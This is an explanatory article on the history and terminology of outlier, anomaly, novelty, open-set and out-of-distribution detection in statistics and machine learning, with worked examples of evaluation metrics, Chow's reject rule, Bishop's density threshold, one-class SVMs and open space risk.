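# Novelty, Open-Set, Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection: How One Problem Acquired Many Names

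## The shared task and its five names

Outlier detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are five names for closely related tasks in statistics and machine learning. In each, a system has to pick out inputs that are unlike its training data, or unlike the rest of the data it is given. Classifiers need this because one with ten categories of photograph will put any photograph into one of the ten, even if it belongs in none of them. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the area, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) mention a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies, but without an added detection step it will label them as dishes.

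A classifier's confidence score also gives little warning. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector combines a detection score with a threshold. The score is a function S that turns each input x into a single number, meant to track how familiar x is. The system accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold, and flags it otherwise. Some authors score strangeness instead of familiarity. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, does this, so a high number in its formula means "flag". Multiplying by −1 turns one version into the other. What happens to a flagged input depends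 on the job. A self-driving car might hand control to the driver, while a system that is supposed to keep learning might save the input as the first example of a new category.

Most of the inventive work is in designing the score. The simplest score in wide use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A neural-network classifier finally computes one raw number per class, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The MSP is the largest of these probabilities. If the classifier rates a photograph as 55% cat, 30% dog and 15% everything else together, the photograph's score is 0.55. Other detectors measure the distance from an input to the training data, or the error a network makes when it compresses the input and tries to rebuild it. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution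 Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) list the scores of two dozen methods by research community, and they include rebuilding error under both novelty detection and open-set recognition.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. The probabilities of a cat-and-dog classifier compare cat with dog but don't measure whether the picture shows either, so the classifier may label an airplane a dog with high confidence. Moving the threshold does not fix this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to all scores that rely on a classifier trained only on known classes, and they see no simple fix.

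### What each name means

Two terms come first. A distribution, roughly, is the pattern of probabilities with which different inputs and labels turn up. In-distribution (ID) data are data of the kind the system trained on, which some communities call "normal" or "known". With that, the five tasks are:

- Outlier detection (OD) finds the odd items in a collection that arrives all at once, with no separate training set.
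- Anomaly detection (AD) flags inputs that deviate from a defined normality, usually without sorting the normal ones into classes.
- Novelty detection (ND) flags inputs of a kind absent from the training data, and many authors treat the name as a synonym of anomaly detection.
- Open-set recognition (OSR) sorts inputs from known classes into those classes and rejects inputs from unknown ones.
- Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags test inputs that come from a different distribution, in practice usually from classes absent in training.

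These sentences overlap a good deal, and so does the research. The *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) still listed all five as related tasks with overlapping goals but different methods and evaluation. Surveys from 2020 onwards have tried to define the differences formally.

### Two ways for data to change

"Different distribution" can mean two things. If a classifier trained on animals and vehicles receives a picture of an apple, none of its classes is correct. This is semantic shift, a change in what the inputs are. If it receives a blurry photograph of a dog, the picture looks unlike the training photographs, but "dog" is still the right answer. This is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look while their correct labels stay the same. In the notation of Yang and colleagues' survey, where X stands for inputs and Y for labels, covariate shift changes only P(X), while semantic shift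 changes P(Y) and therefore P(X) as well.

An ordinary image classifier should ideally flag the apple and still recognise the dog. Existing detectors are not good at this. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. When they added corrupted and restyled pictures of known objects to the known images, most detectors became markedly worse at separating known from unknown.

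In some applications, though, the detector should catch covariate shift. A factory inspection system looks for scratches on a product of the right type. Yang and colleagues also mention medical images, where a cautious designer may want the system to reject anything that departs from its training data in any way. Whether an input counts as out of distribution therefore depends on which changes someone has decided matter.

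### Grading a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when unknown inputs are rare. If one input in a hundred is unknown, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but useless. The choice of threshold also trades missed unknowns against false alarms, and two detectors may be set to different trade-offs, which makes them hard to compare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one.

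For example, three known inputs might have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown inputs scores of 0.7 and 0.3. They form 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one known and one unknown input. The known input has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1 (many papers print these as percentages). Values below 0.5 also occur. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) explains that they mean unknown images tend to get more confidence than known ones.

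Since only the ordering of scores counts, a score can be badly misleading as a measure of confidence and still work as a detector. The MSP of the digit network that was 91% confident about noise separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident about the digits.

A working system, however, has to pick one threshold. The usual measure at a single threshold is FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which is the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. Lower is better, and a detector with no information scores about 95%. With only three known inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold in the example drops to 0.6. The detector then accepts the unknown input at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, so its FPR95 is 50%, even though its AUROC is 0.83.

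That is the definition in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used method called ODIN. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the same name for a different measure. It sets the threshold to flag 95% of the unknown inputs and measures the share of known inputs wrongly flagged. On the same five scores, the threshold must now sit just above 0.7, which wrongly flags one of the three known inputs, the one at 0.6. The "FPR95" is therefore 33% under this definition and 50% under the first.

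While building a classifier for ships and buoys, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another and switch between the two calculations "without explicit clarification". The benchmark *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats known inputs as the positive class, but its version 1.5 treats unknown inputs as positive. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as the share of unknown inputs that pass for known and then links it to "false alarms", although an alarm for unknown inputs would count these as misses. Papers still used both conventions in 2026. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows ODIN, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets its threshold on the anomalies.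 AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the positive class and reversing the scores leaves every pair in the same order. Unlike FPR95 and AUROC, a later measure called AURC takes into account whether the classifier labels the accepted inputs correctly.

### One image collection, all the tasks

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is 32 pixels square and belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. An experimenter can set up every task on the list by dividing the dataset in different ways.

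In one-class novelty detection, researchers train a model on a single class, such as the 5,000 deer in CIFAR-10's training set, then test it on 1,000 new deer mixed with the 9,000 test images of everything else. They usually repeat this with each class as the known one and average the ten results. Deer are not especially hard. Four methods in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reach AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.97 on them, though all four also train on some outside images.

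In another setup, the experimenter trains the system on six classes and holds back the other four. If the system only has to separate the six from the four, the task is multi-class novelty detection. If it must also classify known images among the six, the task is open-set recognition, and the experimenter reports classification accuracy alongside the AUROC. Both tasks can use the same photographs, split and even detection score. The choice of held-back classes presumably matters a good deal, since trucks should be harder to reject when automobiles are among the known classes. The OpenOOD benchmark averages over five different splits.

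In OOD detection, researchers train on all ten classes and take the unknown images from another dataset. A standard choice is SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still includes it among the usual test sets. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in both content and appearance, so a detector may succeed by responding to texture or colour without detecting that a digit is not an animal or vehicle. A harder test uses CIFAR-100, which comes from the same source as CIFAR-10 and has classes that include pickup trucks.

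Outlier detection needs no training set. For example, a detector could be given the 5,000 deer images mixed with fifty images from the other classes, all unlabeled, and have to find the fifty. This example is adapted from one in Yang and colleagues' survey, which uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Some of these variations change the problem itself. A system without a clean training set cannot learn what normal looks like in the way the others can, and a system that must name the known classes has labels that a one-class detector lacks. The choice to draw unknown images from the same collection or a different one looks more like a testing convention, but it still affects the results because it determines how much covariate shift accompanies the semantic shift.

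### Two faults in a vocabulary

The field's vocabulary is flawed because researchers use several names for the same problem and also use the same name for different problems.

Papers use different names for the deer test. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* calls it anomaly detection, while *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows* (2022) calls it outlier detection. *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data* (2021) uses "outlier detection" in its full title, "one-class anomaly detection" above its CIFAR-10 results, and "OOD detection methods" in the caption of a similar table. *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (2018) trains on a single digit with no outliers present, as in novelty detection, but reports the results under the heading of outlier detection.

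Having several names for one task makes papers harder to find. The more serious problem arises when each name acquires its own test sets, because methods for the same task are then never compared. Zhang and colleagues think this has happened to open-set recognition and OOD detection, which they say "are essentially pursuing the same goal" even though researchers develop and compare methods separately in each. They also charted the test sets used in more than a hundred papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern.

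One name can also cover different problems, which is harder to spot because the papers appear to agree. Yang and colleagues define anomaly detection as starting from a predefined normality, while Salehi and colleagues distinguish it by its unfiltered training data, which may contain anomalies. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) reports that detectors got worse when the training data included between 0.5% and 10% outliers. A good result on clean data in one paper therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on contaminated data in another, even if both papers have "anomaly detection" in the title.

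"Out-of-distribution" has the same problem. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. "Semantic shift" is also used inconsistently. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses it for changes that leave an image's label unchanged, nearly the reverse of the usual sense. Machine learning has other terms like these, which *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) calls "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's phrase for words that pack several meanings together.

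Literatures that study the same task under different names should be merged, while a literature that uses one name for several tasks should be split. Merging the wrong literatures would make one name cover even more tasks. So it matters which differences among the five tasks change what a good detector has to do, and which are only conventions about test sets. The historical record can help show how much harm the naming did, through how often researchers reinvented a method that already existed under another name and whether anyone worked differently once common definitions were available. It is hardest to establish whether the separation slowed the building of safe systems, or whether the main obstacles were ones that shared terminology could not have removed.

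## Outliers, rejection, novelty and one-class learning, 1957 to 2012

The oldest of these names came from practical problems. Experimenters deciding whether to keep an odd measurement called it an outlier. Engineers building machines to read business documents used "rejection" for refusing a smudged character. "Novelty" came into use in the early 1990s among people who had to show that a neural network would keep working after installation.

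### Outliers: keeping or discarding a measurement

Frank Grubbs, a statistician at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, published the standard definition of an outlier in 1969. His report *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974), which has the same title as the 1969 article, repeats the definition: an outlier is an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". Either the value is an extreme result of ordinary random variation and should stay in the data, or someone departed from the procedure or wrote down the wrong number. In the second case, the experimenter should look for the cause and may discard the value.

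Grubbs's test helps an experimenter decide whether to investigate a doubtful value. One example has ten breaking strengths of copper wire, in pounds: 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596. The test statistic is the distance of the doubtful value, 596, from the mean in standard deviations, T = (596 − 575.2)/8.70 = 2.39. If all ten values came from one normal distribution, the largest would reach a T of 2.39 little more than 1% of the time, so the experimenter should investigate. A quicker test by Dixon, which uses only the gaps between values, gives 0.462, below its 5% cut-off of 0.477, and so does not flag 596. Grubbs advised relying on T when only one value is in doubt.

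The doubtful value is included in the mean and standard deviation, so a large outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. With ten values, T cannot exceed 2.85 however strong the odd wire is. A second outlier can make the test miss both. If eight wires break at 570 pounds and two at 5,000, T is only 1.90, below the 5% cut-off of about 2.18. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends other tests when an analyst suspects more than one outlier.

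If an engineer had first measured several hundred wires known to be good, neither odd wire could hide the other. The lack of a clean training set therefore changes the mathematics here.

### Rejection: handing over the doubtful cases

C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink. Poor printing and electrical noise could make a 4 resemble a 9, and a machine that had to identify every character would sometimes record the wrong digit without anyone noticing. Chow therefore allowed the machine to leave a doubtful character undecided, for special handling such as a second scan or a human inspector. Chow worked out the theory in a 1957 paper and extended it in another in 1970. Both are reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

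The rule follows from three costs. Suppose that a correct reading costs nothing, a manual inspection costs $1 and an undetected error costs $10. Let m be the probability of the most likely character, given the signal. Accepting that character is wrong with probability 1 − m, so it costs 10(1 − m) dollars on average. Rejecting always costs $1. Rejection is cheaper when 10(1 − m) > 1, which means when m < 0.9. If the machine gives 85% to "4" and 15% to "9", accepting the 4 would cost $1.50 on average and the machine should reject. At 95% accepting would cost 50 cents and the machine should answer. In general, Chow's rule is to reject when

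m < 1 − t, where t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. The threshold t is also an upper limit on the error rate, so the machine in the example will misread at most 10% of characters, and usually far fewer.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline has the same form, since m is the maximum softmax probability if the network's outputs are the true class probabilities. The outputs rarely match those probabilities exactly, which matters even when every input belongs to a known class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Selective classification still uses the reject option, and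 *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* starts from Chow's cost model.

### An input from no known class

All of this concerns ambiguity between known characters. Chow's derivation assumes that the prior probabilities of the known characters add up to one, which leaves no probability for anything else. It also assumes that at least one known character could have produced the signal. In both the 1957 and the 1970 paper, any part of the signal space that no known character could produce is "first deleted". The deletion is harmless in the proof, because under its assumptions such signals never arrive, but an input of an unknown kind may well fall in that part of the space.

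One of Chow's examples shows the gap. Inputs of one class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs of the other are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. Between 0.5 and 1 the classes overlap, the more likely class has a probability of 2/3, and a machine with a strict enough threshold rejects the input. At an input of 3, both densities are zero, so the class probabilities become 0/0 and the rule gives no answer.

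Real noise seldom has such sharp edges, and without them the outcome is worse, because the rule gives a confident answer even for inputs far from both classes. Another of Chow's examples has two classes with normal distributions of equal spread. Suppose their means are 0 and 4, their standard deviation is 1, they are equally common, and t is still 0.1. By Chow's formula, the machine rejects inputs within 0.55 of the midpoint, from 1.45 to 2.55, and accepts all others, however far out. An input of 10 is six standard deviations from the nearer mean, where hardly any known inputs fall. But it is so much further from the other mean that the machine assigns it to the nearer class with near certainty.

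| Input | Highest class probability | Density of known inputs, p(x) | Chow's rule (m < 0.9) | Density threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (typical) | 0.9997 | 0.20 | accept | accept |
| 2 (ambiguous) | 0.5 | 0.054 | reject | accept |
| 10 (far from both) | above 0.9999999 | 0.000000003 | accept | reject |

The reason is a division. In Bayes' theorem the probability of a class C, given an input x, is

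P(C | x) = p(x | C) P(C) / p(x).

Here p(x) is the density of inputs from all known classes combined. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes it as a normalising factor that makes the class probabilities add up to one. If one input is a million times rarer than another under every known class, the numerator and denominator are both a million times smaller, so the class probabilities are the same and no threshold on m can separate the two inputs.

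This also undermines Chow's 1970 result that an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers, because the expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − m over the accepted inputs. Suppose the machine accepts 1,000 characters with an average m of 0.99, which gives an estimate of ten errors. If it also accepts fifty symbols from a foreign alphabet, taking each for a digit with a probability close to 1, the estimate stays at about ten, but the true number of errors rises to about sixty.

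### Bishop's remedy

The obvious repair is to keep p(x) and check its value at each new input. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identifies novel inputs as an important potential source of error once a network is in routine use, and gives a procedure for measuring an input's novelty. The procedure leaves the network unchanged and separately estimates the density of the training inputs, for instance with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every training input and averages the bumps. If the estimated density at a new input falls below a threshold, the network's answer should not be relied on. Bishop tested the procedure on a network that monitored oil flow through pipelines carrying several substances at once.

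One can read the density threshold as Chow's rule with an extra class. Let a share π of inputs be unknown, and suppose that they spread evenly over a large region with constant density u. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(unknown | x) = πu / (πu + (1 − π) p(x)).

This exceeds one half exactly when p(x) < πu/(1 − π), so flagging the inputs that are more likely unknown than known is the same as setting a threshold on p(x). The weakness is that the derivation relies on a guess about what unknown inputs look like. Whether they are "evenly spread" also depends on the measurement scale. If an engineer records the logarithm of a pressure instead of the pressure itself, the densities change by different amounts at different inputs, and the same procedure may flag different ones.

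The table shows that a system needs both rules if it may receive both ambiguous and novel inputs. The density threshold alone accepts the ambiguous input at 2, where the classifier can do no better than chance.

Before Bishop, Smyth and Mellstrom (1992), in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, had already used density estimates to design a classifier that could reject classes absent from its training data. They reported that it recognised data from new classes in a NASA fault-diagnosis task where conventional classifiers failed to. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, used Bayes' rule to combine a model of the inputs with an ordinary classifier, with a prior estimate of how often data come from an unknown source. That paper has "anomaly detection" in its title but "novelty detection" in the first line of its abstract. Roberts and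 Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of normal distributions to recordings of a normal state and used it to detect epileptic seizures. The doctoral thesis of Vasconcelos (1995) lists papers by its author on "spurious patterns", "spurious inputs" and "novelty", all within about a year. The vocabulary was thus inconsistent from the start, sometimes within one person's work, but this doesn't seem to have done much harm at this stage. There were few groups, and in 1994 a workshop at NIPS, the main neural-network conference, had novelty detection in its title.

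The purpose was already what people would now call safety. Many engineers thought neural networks unfit for safety-critical systems, and Bishop answered them in 1995 at a conference on producing dependable systems. He put part of the blame on the software. The manuals of one major commercial package ran to more than 800 pages, and he could not find any discussion in them of how a network performs on new data. Bishop argued that judging the reliability of a prediction requires understanding several effects at once, including the distribution of the inputs, uncertainty about the network's parameters and noise in the training labels.

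### One method under two names

These density models learn from normal data alone, which suited the applications. A refinery has years of records of normal operation but few of failures, and a new failure may not resemble earlier ones. For this reason, *A review of novelty detection* (2014) says one may see the whole task as "one-class classification", in which a model describes only the normal class.

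Estimating a density in many dimensions takes a lot of data, though, and a detector only uses the density to draw a boundary. Looking for the boundary directly is easier. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues did this in *Support vector method for novelty detection* (2000), with what became known as the one-class support vector machine. A longer version, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001), doesn't have "novelty" in its title, so a reader searching for that word would miss it. At about the same time, David Tax and Robert Duin at Delft University of Technology developed support vector data description (SVDD).

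Both methods use a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Such a kernel corresponds to a map φ that sends each input to a point in a space of many dimensions, where k(x, y) equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The two methods draw different shapes in that space.

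The one-class support vector machine looks for a plane that separates the n training points from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. Formally, it minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is the direction of the plane, ρ is its offset, and ξᵢ is the amount by which training point i falls on the wrong side. The user chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1 that caps the share of training points left outside.

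SVDD looks for the smallest ball that holds the training points. It minimises

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where R is the radius and a the centre. The user chooses C, the price of leaving a point outside.

Software usually solves the "dual" form of such problems, in which the unknowns are weights αᵢ, one for each training point. To get there, one adds a multiplier αᵢ for each constraint and sets the derivatives to zero. For the plane this gives w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and for the ball it gives a = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ). In both cases the weights must add up to one. After substitution the problems are:

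- One-class support vector machine: minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn).
- SVDD: maximise Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

Suppose that k(x, x) is the same number c for every x, as with the Gaussian kernel, where c is 1. Since the weights add up to one, the first sum in the SVDD problem is always c and can be dropped. Maximising the remaining term, −Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), is the same as minimising the double sum in the other problem, because the factor ½ doesn't change where the minimum lies. If C = 1/(νn), the limits on the weights also agree, and the two problems have the same solution.

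The detectors then accept the same inputs. SVDD accepts x if its squared distance from the centre, c − 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + ‖a‖², is at most R². Rearranged, this says

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ (c + ‖a‖² − R²)/2.

The one-class support vector machine accepts x if the same weighted sum is at least ρ. Any training point whose weight lies strictly between the two limits is on both boundaries, so the two thresholds are equal. Geometrically, when k(x, x) is constant, the kernel maps every input onto the surface of a sphere centered at the origin. A plane cuts a cap off that surface, and a suitable ball covers the same cap.

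Bishop's density estimate belongs to the same family. At ν = 1, each of the n weights can be at most 1/n and they must sum to one, so each equals 1/n. The score is then the average of the kernels centered on the training points, which with a Gaussian kernel is the kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. Smaller values of ν allow larger weights on fewer points, mostly near the edge of the data.

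With other kernels the equivalence can fail badly. Suppose the training values are 4, 5 and 6, the kernel is plain multiplication, so that k(x, x) = x², and the settings allow no training errors. SVDD then accepts only the interval from 4 to 6. The one-class support vector machine, which has to separate the data from the origin, accepts everything from 4 upwards, including an input of 100 that SVDD would reject.

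This is an early case of one method under two names, and the equivalence has been proved. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves pointed out the connection in 2001, and Tax and Duin discussed it too, so nobody had to rediscover it decades later. If a results table lists both methods with a Gaussian kernel and gives them different scores, the difference comes from how someone set ν, C and the kernel width.

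### Where the surveys drew the borders

By the early 2000s there was enough of this work to need reviews. Markou and Singh's *Novelty detection* (2003) defined its subject as identifying data that were absent from a learning system's training. It reviewed statistical methods in one paper and neural networks in a companion paper. Its bibliography includes work on reject options and outliers as well as novelty, so it treated methods for Chow's problem (rejection) and Grubbs's (outliers) as methods for Bishop's (novelty detection).

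Six years later, *Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) covered much of the same material under a different name. The two bibliographies share, for example, Barnett and Lewis's textbook on outliers and a 1999 report on novelty detection in text. Chandola and colleagues treated "anomaly" and "outlier" as the two most common names for the same thing and listed several more, such as "discordant observations", "exceptions" and "contaminants". They distinguished novelty detection because a system that finds a novel pattern typically adds it to its model of what is normal, whereas an anomaly stays abnormal. For example, a new topic in a discussion group is a novelty, while a fraudulent payment is an anomaly.

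That difference matters to whoever runs the system, but it concerns what happens after a point is flagged. The same score and threshold work for both, and Chandola and colleagues accepted that methods for one are often used for the other, as did Ruff and colleagues in a 2021 review. Chandola and colleagues also divided methods by the labels in the training data, which matters more for the design of a detector. Their three groups were methods trained on: labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data, normal examples only, or unlabelled data. Grubbs's wires belong in the unlabelled group, and Bishop's pipeline in the group with normal examples only. This division reflects a mathematical difference, since it determines whether outliers can corrupt the model of normality. Unfortunately, the names do not match the groups, and under the 2009 scheme an "anomaly detection" paper may belong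 to any of the three.

Researchers working on the related problem of dataset shift had the same complaint. Dataset shift occurs when the data a classifier meets in use differ from its training data. Their aim is usually to keep the classifier accurate, not to flag the inputs that differ. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), found that "concept shift", "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fractures between data" often meant the same thing, and that one term sometimes meant different things. They therefore defined each kind of shift by which probabilities change. Besides covariate shift, they defined prior probability shift, in which the classes become more or less common, so P(y) changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

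An unknown class fits into this scheme as an extreme prior probability shift, in which a class's share rises from zero in training to some positive value in use. The standard correction divides the network's outputs by the class shares in training, multiplies them by the shares in use and rescales the results. Bishop explains it with the example of tumours, which are rare in the population but which a designer may deliberately over-represent in training. The correction fails for a class that was absent from training, because the old share is zero and the network has no output to correct.

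## Open-set recognition, 2013 to 2018

Computer-vision researchers treated classes absent from training as a separate problem, which they called open-set recognition. The name came from tests of face recognition. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) describes how a system compares each face with a gallery of enrolled people, though in real use only a fraction of the faces belong to anyone in the gallery. An "open-set" test included strangers, and systems usually handled them by requiring the best match to reach a threshold.

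In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalized the problem of open-set recognition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They used "classification" to mean choosing among a given set of classes, and "recognition" to mean finding a few known classes among far more unlisted things. In recognition, "unknown" must therefore always be a possible answer.

### A boundary on one side only

Their example is a linear support vector machine trained to distinguish dogs from frogs and birds. It places a plane between the dogs and the other animals, as far from both groups as possible, and labels everything on one side "dog". Because the plane limits the dog region in only one direction, a raccoon can land on the dog side, far from any dog in the training set, and the machine will still label it a dog.

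The reject option doesn't help here. In the version Scheirer and colleagues discuss, a two-class machine gives no answer when the probabilities are close to chance, which happens near the plane. The raccoon is far from the plane, so the machine assigns its label a high probability, just as Chow's rule did for the input at 10. In 2014 Jain, Scheirer and Boult wrote in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* that Chow's proof of optimality does not hold for open sets. Nobody can compute p(x) in Bayes' theorem when some classes are unlisted, so the paper's method doesn't divide by it, and all the classes can score low at once.

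### Open space risk

Since the training data do not show where dogs end, Scheirer and colleagues gave the learning method a second quantity to keep small. Open space is the region far from any known training example. Open space risk is the fraction of the region labelled as known that lies in open space:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball around the training examples, and O is the part of it that counts as open. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, make O precise by cutting a small ball around each training example out of S. The full objective is to choose the f that minimises

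R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the known training data and λ sets how much that error matters. The first term alone would favour a classifier that accepts almost nothing. The second takes no account of what happens far from the data.

A single plane does very badly on the first term. Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius r, S has radius R, and the space between them counts as open. If the plane passes through the centre, the open space risk is 1 − (r/R)^d, where d is the number of measurements per input. With two measurements and R ten times r, the risk is 0.99. With the 3,780 measurements per image used in Scheirer and colleagues' object tests, it is practically 1 even if R is only 1% larger than r.

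Their first remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. As S grows, the share of it inside a slab of fixed thickness shrinks to zero. In object tests where the machines had seen only three other classes in training, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false positives than the ordinary linear one. But the slab is unbounded, so it contains points arbitrarily far from any dog, even when the measured risk is near zero. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, solved this problem by requiring the probability of a class to fall as an input moves away from the known data, so that a threshold on the probability encloses a limited region. Bendale and Boult proved that some threshold always brings the open space risk to zero, but acknowledged that a classifier using that threshold may barely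 generalise.

The objective is close to Bishop's older density threshold. Suppose a detector's loss is the volume it accepts plus λ times the share of known inputs it rejects. Accepting a small volume dV around x adds dV to the loss and subtracts λp(x)dV, so the best detector accepts x exactly when p(x) > 1/λ, which is Bishop's rule. The match is not exact, since open space risk is a ratio and ignores the space near training examples, but both rest on the same guess. Scheirer and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, by which all labels are equally likely where there is no evidence, and Bishop's threshold follows from spreading unknown inputs evenly. Open space risk therefore also depends on the measurement scale.

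### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a number for how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)).

The target classes are those the system must identify, and the test classes include both known and unknown ones. With six known and four unknown classes, there are six training classes, six target classes and ten test classes, so openness is 1 − √(12/16) ≈ 0.134. With no unknown classes, it is 1 − √(12/12) = 0.

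The formula reproduces the values in the paper's face test, which had 12 enrolled people and an openness of 24% with 30 people in the test and 52% with 94. For the object tests, the paper gives 42% when a machine trains on 30 other classes and 82% when it trains on three. The formula reproduces these values if one counts all 88 test classes as targets and leaves the class that the machine is learning out of the training count. Openness can also fall below zero, its supposed minimum. A detector for one digit that trains on all ten digits and is tested on the same ten has an openness of 1 − √(20/11) = −0.35.

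Openness depends on the number of known and unknown classes, not on how similar they are. A split with six known animal classes and four unknown vehicle classes has an openness of 13%, the same as a six-four split in which automobiles are known and trucks are unknown.

### Splitting the classes of one dataset

For their 2013 object recognition tests, Scheirer and colleagues drew known classes from the Caltech 256 image collection and unknown test images from ImageNet. They wanted to avoid rewarding a classifier for learning the quirks of a single collection, but as a result the known and unknown test images differed in source as well as in content.

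Jain and colleagues introduced what became the usual convention of randomly splitting one dataset into known and held-back classes, which they called "cross-class-validation". They used two datasets that had been considered solved, MNIST and LETTER, a set of printed letters. For MNIST, they trained on six of the ten digits and tested with up to four unknown ones added. For LETTER, they trained on 15 of the 26 letters and added up to 11. They repeated each test with 20 random draws. A standard classifier got about 98% of digits right when all ten were known, but did much worse once unknown digits appeared, even with a reject threshold.

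For every method that produced probabilities, Jain and colleagues set the reject threshold at half the openness, or 0.067 for six known and four unknown digits. This made the tests easier than real use, because an engineer could not set the threshold this way without knowing how many unknown classes would appear.

The theory also discouraged training on outside data. In the 2013 definition, unknown classes appear only in testing. Other known classes may serve as counterexamples, as frogs and birds do for the dog detector, but nobody has a list of the rest. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, used Donald Rumsfeld's terms to explain that an engineer can train an "other" class on known unknowns but cannot collect examples of all the unknown unknowns. Scheirer and colleagues also argued that a classifier may pick up the bias of whatever negative examples it is trained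 on.

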